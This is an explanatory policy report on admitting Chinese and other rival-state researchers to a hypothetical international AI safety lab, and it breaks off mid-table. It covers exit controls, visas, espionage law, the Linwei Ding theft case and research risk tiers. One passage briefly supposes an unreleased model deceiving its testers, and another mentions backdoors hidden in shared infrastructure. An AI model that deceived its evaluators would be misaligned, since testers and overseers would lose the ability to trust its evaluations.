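# Admitting Chinese and other rival-state scientists to an international AI safety lab

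## The researchers, the lab and the permissions they need

An international AI safety lab would be a research institute, funded jointly by several governments, that studies how to test, understand and control AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, so a lab seeking the strongest researchers would want to hire from both. It might also want Russians, Iranians and others whose governments are on bad terms with its funders. Here, a "rival-state scientist" is a researcher whose citizenship, employer or training ties them to a state that the lab's host or main funders treat as a strategic rival. By this definition, an American at a lab in Shanghai would also be a rival-state scientist.

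A scientist from China or another rival state needs more than a job offer to join the lab. Their own government may have to let them leave, the host country has to let them in, a security office may have to clear them to work on the subject, and the lab has to decide what they may open on its computers. They also have to be able to go home afterwards. Separate authorities control these steps, and approval from one does not oblige the others to agree.

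### The lab

The lab is a hypothetical one funded by several states. It publishes much of its work but also holds material it cannot publish, such as developers' unreleased models or the results of tests on whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor that China, Russia, the United States and others are building in France. The Project would have large computing resources, its own engineers, and access to advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them. It would publish its safety findings for use in every country. It would not have to be a treaty organisation, though a treaty has advantages. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that CERN's convention gives it direct government funding and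 the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental body, and that this makes it better insulated from political pressure than any national lab.

The 2023 proposal calls for broad membership in the long run, so that people around the world recognise the research and act on it. But staff with access to a model might copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), imitate the model from its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. One proposed remedy is to restrict membership, but a lab that restricted it enough to remove the risk from rival-state scientists would no longer be very international.

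*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a different kind of lab. Washington and Beijing would merge two of their best AI companies to build the most capable models in the world, so that neither country fears falling behind. American and Chinese staff there would be meant to share know-how. A safety lab that holds other companies' unreleased models has to stop know-how from spreading, because it has promised those companies to keep their secrets.

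As of December 2026, no publicly funded AI safety lab is known to have both American and Chinese staff. There are only some talks and two separate international groups, neither of which is a laboratory. The United States belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, and China is not among them. China has its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in July 2026 to found it, with headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more states soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American, with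 some Europeans, which implies that the United States is not a member.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Diplomats can hold such a dialogue on visas lasting a few days, without the office space and computer access that researchers at a lab need.

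Chinese and American scientists have cooperated more than their governments have. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China passed Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Co-authorship has probably lasted partly because two people can write a paper together without crossing a border. Workshops continue too. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* mentions a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai between Chinese scholars and the US-based Safe AI Forum. The closest thing to a shared workplace is a private research laboratory that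 Microsoft set up in China in 1998. A team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in deep learning, in 2015. This shows that an American institution can produce good AI research in China, but it is weaker evidence about a public lab holding sensitive models in 2026.

### The five permissions

Someone who wants to work at the lab in person, and to have a normal life afterwards, needs five permissions, in roughly this order:

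1. Leaving home. An exit control is a rule or practice by which a state stops its own citizens from travelling abroad or makes them ask first. China's travel approvals for scientists are the main example here. The lab has no say in the decision and may never learn the reason for a refusal.
2. Entering the host country. This means a visa. The best-known obstacle is Proclamation 10043, the US presidential order of May 2020 that bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on F visas (for students) or J visas (for exchange visitors, including visiting researchers).
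3. Clearance for the field. Some states check people by subject as well as by identity. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, or ATAS, is a security clearance that many foreign students and researchers need in sensitive fields and that a foreign historian would never meet.
4. Access inside the lab. A researcher with a visa and an office may still not be allowed to touch a given model. The lab may have its own rules, and so may the host state. The law may treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", even if nobody leaves the building.
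5. Returning home safely. The researcher has to be able to go back without losing a job, a passport or their liberty. Americans need this as well. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage linked to China that also prosecuted academics.

Access is the only one of these that the lab partly controls, and it comes in degrees. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that people who design tests for models, or attack models to find their weaknesses, can often work through an API, which lets them send questions and receive answers without seeing the model itself. People who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may do. So a lab could admit someone to one project and keep them off another. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish between subjects by how risky they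 are for rivals to share. They favour verification methods and shared protocols. They are more wary of tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, because the work can expose security secrets, and they warn that a malicious partner might hide a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure.

Unlike a visa and the other permissions, safe return is not issued by any office. Researchers can only guess from the treatment of others how their own government, or its successor, will regard two years at a foreign-funded lab.

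Requiring five permissions can also exclude most candidates even if no single office is especially strict. For illustration, if each permission were granted four times in five and the outcomes were independent, only about one candidate in three would get all five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Real outcomes are not independent, because a degree from the wrong university can count against the same person at the consulate, at the clearance office and inside the lab. Some candidates will therefore get every permission easily, and others will be refused everywhere. A count of refusals also misses everyone who looked at the list of permissions and did not apply.

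### Citizenship, employer, training and residence

"Chinese researcher" can mean a person with a Chinese passport, an employee of a Chinese institution, a graduate of a Chinese university or someone who lives in China. Often all four are true of the same person. Cases are harder when only some are true, because each rule depends on a different combination of them.

Proclamation 10043 applies only to Chinese citizens with past or present links to a suspect Chinese institution. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) lists the links that count: receiving funding from the institution, doing research for it, working there or studying there. The order doesn't cover a French citizen with a degree from a suspect university. It could cover a Chinese citizen who took every degree in Canada, but that person has had few chances to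 form such links.

Some of these attributes are easier to change than others. An engineer can resign from a company, and a few people can change their citizenship after years of waiting, but nobody can undo a first degree, which most people chose at about eighteen. Residence matters because a state can physically hold back only people who are inside its borders. A Chinese citizen already working in Europe can take a train to the lab without Beijing's approval, but may not be allowed to leave China again after their first visit home.

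Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, cautions that publication databases record where authors work, not their citizenship. Bucknall and colleagues' figures on joint safety papers also use the country of the author's organisation. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts as American in such data, even though a visa officer would treat that person as Chinese.

### Military-civil fusion and the Seven Sons

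Much foreign screening of Chinese scientists is based on the idea of military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian science and industry to strengthen its armed forces. The policy is older than Xi Jinping's rule, but Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, has promoted it and raised its status. Murphy describes the aim as closer connections between civilian and military research. The American proclamation has a more pointed definition, in which fusion means Chinese action "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military ends.

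There is no agreed definition of military-civil fusion. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that American government documents define it in several ways, and that Chinese government researchers were asking for a formal definition in 2018. Chinese writers have cited the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 American law on commercialising university research, as an example of American military-civil fusion. By that standard, much of what any research university does would count too. Analysts also disagree about how far the policy has been carried out. Some say it runs through all of Chinese science and technology, while others call it a goal that Beijing has yet to reach. This matters because the first view makes any Chinese computer scientist suspect by default, while the second implies that an official should look for an actual link. The evidence was thin when Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote, because most empirical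 studies had looked at private companies rather than universities.

Because this concept is so vague, screeners tend to rely on lists of universities. Most of these lists start with the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of Chinese universities with close historical ties to the defence industry. The table gives the year in which the US Commerce Department added each one to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there, and figures that Zwetsloot and colleagues collected from the universities' own reports.

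| University | Added to US Entity List | Graduates in 2019 | Of these, went on to study abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | 2001 | 6,573 | 837 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 2020 | 7,349 | 785 |
| Harbin Engineering University | 2020 | 5,843 | 233 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 2020 | 7,865 | 609 |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 2020 | 7,241 | 2,264 |
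| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 2020 | 6,277 | 295 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2012 | 6,334 | 343 |

Together that is about 5,400 people in one year, or 11 per cent of the graduates. One Nanjing university supplies over two-fifths of the 5,400 and looks like an outlier.

The seven fall between military academies and ordinary universities. After 1949 China copied the Soviet system, in which ministries ran their own specialised universities. A defence commission took charge of the original seven in 1961. Most Chinese universities left their ministries after a 1999 reform, but these did not. In 2008 they passed to the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the defence industry as well as telecommunications and software. According to Murphy, the ministry funds them, helps appoint their leaders and sends officials to guide their work.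 A disproportionate share of their graduates go to defence contractors. The universities also publish heavily in electrical engineering and computer science, and in 2022 their most frequent foreign co-authors were American.

The label is only a rough guide to military ties. Membership has changed since 1961, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University is no longer one of the seven. Plenty of military work happens elsewhere, since more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for secret weapons research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank whose ratings many foreign institutions consult, keeps a database of universities' defence links. It had grown to include nearly 100 civilian universities when The Strategist published *How China's military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities*. A degree from one of the seven also does not show what its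 holder studied, or for whom. Murphy recommends that institutions consider the project, the person and the field before they refuse an applicant.

### Five hypothetical researchers

The five invented researchers below show how the rules apply. Each has an offer of the same two-year post at the lab, on a team that tests unreleased models.

| Researcher | Citizenship | Employer | Training | Lives in |
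|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chinese | A leading Chinese AI company | No Seven Sons degree | China |
| B | Chinese | A civilian public university in Beijing, where B is a professor | No Seven Sons degree | China |
| C | Chinese | A university outside China, where C is a postdoc | First degree from Harbin Institute of Technology | Outside China |
| D | American, born in China | An American university, with federal grants | No Seven Sons degree | United States |
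| E | Iranian | None yet | Doctorate in computer science | Iran |

A and B have no Seven Sons degree, so any trouble they meet comes from their passport or their employer. A knows how a frontier model is built, which makes A valuable to the lab and to the company and country A would be leaving. B works for the state on open research, but B's employer may still look risky from abroad. ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker* classes Peking University as civilian but rates it "High" risk.

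C has left China and works for a foreign university, but has a degree from an institution that ASPI rates "Very High". Many people are in the same position. In the year before Proclamation 10043, 199 of Harbin Institute of Technology's 2019 graduates went straight on to further study in the United States alone.

D counts as a rival-state scientist only if the lab is in China or gets much of its money there. At a lab in an allied country, D's nationality is no barrier, but American investigators might later view D's foreign salary and Chinese colleagues with suspicion. E has no connection to China, and a lab with a careful policy for A, B and C could still have no lawful way to pay E.

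## The arguments for and against admitting them

A lab could avoid most of this trouble by hiring only people whom no government office is likely to refuse. Supporters of hiring rival-state scientists anyway give three reasons. China trains and employs a large share of the best AI researchers. Its companies build models close to the best in the world, so safety methods have to reach those companies too. Governments are also more likely to believe findings that their own scientists helped to produce. Opponents reply that secrets would leak to rival states, and Beijing has reasons to fear that Chinese secrets would leak abroad.

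### China's share of the researchers

A common way to count top AI researchers is to look at who publishes at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference held each December. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled the authors of papers accepted in 2019 and 2022. It recorded where each person worked and where they took their first degree, which serves as a rough proxy for country of origin. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with the earlier figures in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

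| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | 50% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, still in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

NeurIPS papers may overstate China's strength in AI. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted and that Chinese companies tend to publish more, while many of the best Americans work in secretive labs. So 37 per cent is probably too high an estimate of China's share of the people who could build or test a frontier model.

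Other counts, which measure different things, also show that China has a large share of AI research. *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (The Star, 2026) reports that mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the top 50 institutions' contribution to ICLR, another leading conference, in April 2026. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a count by the data firm Digital Science, which found 30,000 active AI researchers in China and as many Chinese AI publications in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Volume is a poor measure of quality, but the same analysis also credits China with more than 40 per cent of the world's citations in the field.

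Stanford HAI's ranking of countries by number of AI researchers and developers cannot be used to compare the United States with China, because its data provider tracks only talent outside China. *Inside the AI Index* (2026) states that the United States has the most of any country "by far", and the full *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American number at 220,520.

None of these counts separates safety research from the rest of AI, and a lab would need at most a few hundred people. It could also find Chinese-trained researchers without recruiting from China. About 35 per cent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later.

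A lab could therefore recruit people like C, the postdoc outside China, for general skill, and it would lose a great deal if it turned them away because of a degree. But they could not tell it how the leading Chinese companies work today. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. People with that experience mostly live in China and resemble A, the company engineer.

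### Whether safety methods can travel without people

Chinese models are good enough for their safety to matter abroad. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. The comparison covers released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. But a company some months behind the leaders will soon have whatever dangerous abilities the leaders have now. Many American startups also build on Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, as Sheehan and Zhuang note, so a weakness in a Chinese company's safety training can end up in an American product.

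Chinese researchers could learn the lab's methods by reading its papers, without working there. Many AI methods have spread this way, including residual networks, which came from Microsoft's laboratory in China. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority, and did so without setting up a joint laboratory. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Chinese companies can also adopt safety rules in parallel with Western ones, and in 2024 a first group of 17 signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

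This objection is strong for any method that a paper can describe in full. It is weaker when the useful knowledge lies in failed attempts or unwritten engineering details, and weaker still when the result depends on a model that readers cannot examine. A lab that tests unreleased models would produce many results of that last kind, and a Chinese company would see only a summary with the important parts missing. The premise therefore supports publishing as much as possible and hiring Chinese staff mainly for work that the lab cannot publish, which is also the work that security officials most want to protect.

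### Trust in the findings

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Coordination is enough to spread a method, but the argument from trust supports collaboration.

Verification is the best example. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, and each relied on monitoring devices in the other's data centres, neither would be likely to trust a device the other had designed alone. Bucknall and colleagues argue that joint development makes both sides more confident in the result and so more likely to use it, and that cooperation should begin as far down the chain of hardware, software and procedures as possible. They cite the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests,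 as a step that helped arms control agreements along.

Here too there are substitutes. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, drew on 30 countries, including the United States and China, without anyone sharing an office. But it reviewed published research, which any reader could look up, whereas readers of a report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers would have to take the testers' word for it. Another substitute is a verifiable audit, in which outsiders can check mathematically that someone ran a test as reported. That could considerably reduce the need for trust if the methods were ready for large models, but Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking computer use as nascent, and formal proofs about language models as far too undeveloped to rely on.

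The evidence for the trust premise is mostly analogy. Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and expressly left its specific benefits to others. It is also unclear whose presence would reassure Beijing. A professor like B, who keeps a post at a public university in the capital, could go home and vouch for a result. C may be just as good a scientist, but Chinese officials have less reason to rely on the word of someone who left years ago. So the scientists who would add most to trust, like B, are among the hardest to admit.

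### What safety research can give away

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which joint safety work could harm one of the partners. Three of them require no bad intent, so people can oppose admission without believing that Chinese researchers are dishonest.

Safety research can make AI more capable in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models both better behaved and more useful. A state that hoped to keep such gains for itself would not want to help produce them in public.

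A rival could also gain more than its partner. Testers have to get a model to perform as well as it can on a dangerous task, or they will underestimate the danger. The techniques they use can also improve a model directly. An instruction to "think step by step" raised models' scores on many tasks, and developers later built step-by-step reasoning into some models. Even a good test can help a rival, because it gives engineers a score to improve.

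The work may expose secrets unrelated to AI itself. Researchers need to know a country's digital infrastructure well, including its weak points, to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it. A partner with bad intentions could also misuse shared computers or hide a backdoor in shared software.

Unreleased models have since become more sensitive. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that while testing such models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

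A researcher on the testing team of an international lab might have seen that result before anyone could replace the affected systems. A leak would have been serious whatever the researcher's nationality, but an American company would have particular reason not to lend such a model to a lab with Chinese staff. China could object as well, since Americans at the lab would learn first about weaknesses in systems that Chinese banks may use. This is a strong argument for keeping some staff away from some models, which a lab can do by setting different levels of access. It is an argument against employing them at all only if the lab cannot keep its projects separate.

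### The National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 28 June 2017, is the usual reason for thinking that even an honest Chinese researcher is a risk. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" according to law. Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, noted that Article 14 authorises the intelligence agencies to insist on this support, and contrasted the law with China's more defensive Counterespionage Law. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to help Chinese intelligence services.

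Others read Article 7 more narrowly. Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, accepted that it obliges citizens to support intelligence work but said it authorises nothing pre-emptive. According to The Diplomat (2019), this defence might lead readers to the opposite conclusion. A similar dispute arose over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. According to the Financial Times, the law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law does not compel Huawei to carry out "malicious activities", because the constitution protects privacy. Lester Ross, a Beijing partner at the American firm WilmerHale, called this defence disingenuous, and the Chinese lawyer Wang Congwei said that a company could not refuse. Several lawyers thought refusal would be hardest when the data was already in China. A lab outside China could at least avoid that situation by keeping its data out of the country.

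Carlsson (2025) concludes in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish study of the law, that Article 7 does apply to Chinese citizens who live abroad. But she finds that it changed little in practice, because Chinese citizens already had to cooperate when the security services asked. That duty comes from the power of the party-state and from custom, and courts offer little protection against it. Much of this dispute therefore seems irrelevant, since a favorable reading of Article 7 would not help someone whose parents in China had just been visited by the police.

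A foreign passport offers limited protection. China does not recognise dual nationality, and it has sometimes refused to accept that a person is no longer a Chinese citizen. Its authorities insist that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed his Chinese citizenship. Carlsson adds that relatives or property in China give officials a way to pressure people whatever their nationality.

If she is right, a ban on Chinese citizens is a poor answer to the risk. It would exclude C even if C had no close family left in China, but admit D, the China-born American, even if D had a brother in Shanghai. The lab would do better to ask what pressure each applicant might face and to limit what they could hand over. It should not expect this to remove the risk, because a researcher under threat may hide it, and a lab cannot protect a family in another country. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence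 Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, notes that the law led other countries to scrutinise all Chinese citizens. On Carlsson's account, publishing the duty alarmed foreigners more than it changed what Beijing could demand.

### The theft at Google

At least one Chinese employee of a leading American company has been found guilty of stealing AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, founded Zhisuan in 2023, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage for stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a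 foreign government.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that no rational jury could have found that link to the Chinese government proved, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trial had produced no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone who did. The seven theft convictions stand, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

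Google lost the documents whether Ding wanted to help China or to get rich, so the theft matters more than the motive to a lab that has promised to protect a developer's secrets. But the motive affects how the lab should prevent theft. A ban on Chinese staff makes most sense if the Chinese state is directing the thefts. If the main danger is an employee who hopes to start a company, controls on copying files matter more, and they have to cover everyone.

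Suspicion of China may also have influenced the decision to prosecute Ding. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records Judge Chhabria's remark in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country. State involvement is hard to prove even when the state owns the defendant. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that prosecutors dropped charges mid-trial against Pangang, the first enterprise owned by the Chinese government to be prosecuted for economic espionage. They had accused it of taking part in a scheme to steal DuPont's process for making a titanium product. But a lack of proof does not rule out state involvement, since a competent intelligence service would leave little evidence.

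One conviction is also not enough to estimate how likely a given recruit is to steal. An official would have to compare the number of thefts with the number of Chinese-trained people in American AI, who make up about a third of NeurIPS authors in the United States. The earlier prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative are a separate matter and mostly did not concern stolen AI.

### Beijing's fears about leaks and poaching

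Chinese officials could make much the same case against letting A or B go. The NCSC reports that Beijing regards information leaving China as a national security risk. The revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) defines espionage in Article 4 to include illegally providing any document, data or material related to national security, even if it is not a state secret. Carlsson points out that the law does not say exactly what the national interest covers. Recent changes have also added a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed.

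Conversations at a safety lab could cause trouble under these rules. A might explain to a colleague why a certain safety test fails on the models of A's old company, and so reveal how the company trains them. B might mention how many chips a Beijing university has. Neither could be sure beforehand that the remark was legal. Their employers have reason to worry too, because Chinese organisations are liable for leaks to foreigners. Carlsson expects this to make some of them wary of hiring foreign staff. An American at a lab in Shanghai would also have to consider the risk of detention. Carlsson notes that since the Counterespionage Law took effect, China has detained several foreigners who were working there.

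Beijing also has grounds to fear that researchers who took a two-year post at a well-funded foreign lab would not come back. About 90 per cent of Chinese students who took doctorates in the United States have historically stayed there. A leaked list of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" lab in 2025 described half of them as coming from China. The Chinese government spends money to reverse this flow. The Economist reports that programmes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing.

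The fear that Chinese scientists who go abroad will not return was better founded in 2019 than it is now. Among NeurIPS authors from China with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Johnston and Zegart found that 70 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that how long someone had spent in the United States did not predict whether they went back.

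Differences in the samples explain much of the gap between this result and the 87 in 100 who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already worked in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. A lab cannot tell from either sample how many of its own Chinese recruits would go home after two years.

Time abroad can benefit China a good deal. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned, two founded companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before starting Moonshot AI. American officials tend to count such a career as a loss, just as Chinese officials count the 87 who stayed. Whichever country a researcher chose after leaving the lab, one of the two governments could see the choice as a loss. Secondments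 with a guaranteed job at home might ease Beijing's worry about poaching, but they would increase Washington's worry about what the returning researcher had learned.

### Sorting the research by risk

Because the dangers differ so much between projects, it makes sense to decide admission by research subject as well as by person. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research on each of their four risks.

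| Area | Makes AI more capable generally | Helps a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
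| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

No area scores worse than moderate, which is more encouraging than much of the security debate suggests. But the scores are judgements rather than measurements. They date from April 2025, before the cryptographic discoveries, and no author gave an affiliation in China. A Chinese panel might be more concerned about verification, which could involve foreign inspectors visiting Chinese data centres.

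The four areas are also broad, and the details in the paper suggest a finer ranking by risk. Shared definitions of an "AI incident", rules for reporting one, and reviews of published research leak almost nothing. Work on the reliability of tests, such as checking whether a model has already seen the questions in its training data, is nearly as safe. So are tests for false or biased answers, and a mixed team would do better than an American one on tests in several languages. Software for running tests is also low-risk, and the British and Singaporean governments' institutes have already shared theirs with other countries.

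Verification that depends on hardware is more sensitive, because its designers may need to know how the latest chips work. The lab can manage the danger of a hidden backdoor by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. A shared computing cluster carries more risk because someone could use it to build a harmful system, though partners using the same machines would be more likely to notice.

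The most sensitive work includes testing whether models can help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and developing methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. After December 2026, a rating of "moderate" looks too low for cyber tests on the strongest unreleased models. A, B, C, D and E all have offers to test unreleased models, so they are applying for some of the lab's most sensitive work. The lab could instead offer A or B a post studying test reliability on older models and still get most of what it wanted from them.

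## China's controls on scientists leaving the country

Before any consulate considers a visa, a researcher living in China may need permission to leave from an employer, officials who monitor important AI staff, or both. A ministry can also impose an exit ban, which border officers enforce at the airport. Employers have controlled travel for decades. Reports of controls on staff at private AI companies date from 2025 and 2026. Since 15 September 2026, a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, has also tied exit bans to breaches of technology trade rules.

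### Passport custody and travel approval

Beijing has for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). It has also held those of nuclear scientists, and the limits have sometimes covered relatives, according to a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (Wu 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Typically the employer keeps the passport and returns it for trips it has approved.

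An employer's travel rules are separate from an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that travelling without an employer's approval, or failing to hand back a passport, is generally an internal matter. Border officers stop a traveller only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban and notified them. A ministry can impose a ban even if a university has approved the trip.

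A professor cannot travel if the university is holding their passport or a ministry has banned them from leaving, but the lab has a better chance of solving the first problem. It can write to the university, agree on the length of the leave and promise that the professor will return. A ministry may not even admit that it has imposed a ban.

The rules for public officials cover only some of the people on a public payroll. Song and Guan point out that who counts as a public official depends on a person's actual position and duties. The category includes civil servants, managers of state companies and people who perform public functions in public institutions. A dean who controls a budget probably counts, while a professor who only teaches and does research may not. The university can still have its own travel rules for both.

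### Private companies and the Manus case

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that US authorities would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. The DeepSeek report is more worrying for an international lab, because staff could follow the travel advice and still work in a third country, but they could not travel abroad without a passport.

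Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus then made officials more anxious. Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In March 2026 China barred its chief executive from leaving the country, according to press reports cited in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) by CISTEC, the Japanese export-control body. Nusca reports that the ban covered the company's co-founders. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* records that in April the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

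InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the Manus deal deepened officials' fears about losing technology and talent. The deal is therefore a likely trigger for the 2026 measures, although the reports about DeepSeek show that the fears were older. The case also shows that a foreign headquarters does little to protect people who are physically in China, and a contract with a foreign lab would presumably protect them no better.

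On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that agencies had begun to restrict travel by people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those whom officials considered strategically important needed approval before any trip abroad. They included startup founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether seniority or the type of work determined who needed approval.

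On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (Huang, 2026), another Newtalk report. The rule was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it applied to the families of all restricted staff. Officials planned to add more people over time.

Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources. Newtalk, Fortune and InternetUA repeat Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm the story. It is plausible, since China stopped the founders of Manus from leaving, but nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse them.

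These reports are also hard to match to the published law. Bloomberg's sources describe people who need approval to leave because of their own work or a relative's. But Song and Guan say that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and the article on exit bans in the 2026 regulation does not mention relatives. One possible basis is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. Article 12 lets State Council departments bar a citizen from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, even if they have broken no rule. Alternatively, officials may simply telephone the company, which would leave an engineer with no written decision to appeal.

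### The regulation of September 2026

Article 4 of the State Council's regulation on exit and entry gives three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates the 19-article regulation to 22 July. The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) contains the text and an English translation.

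| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
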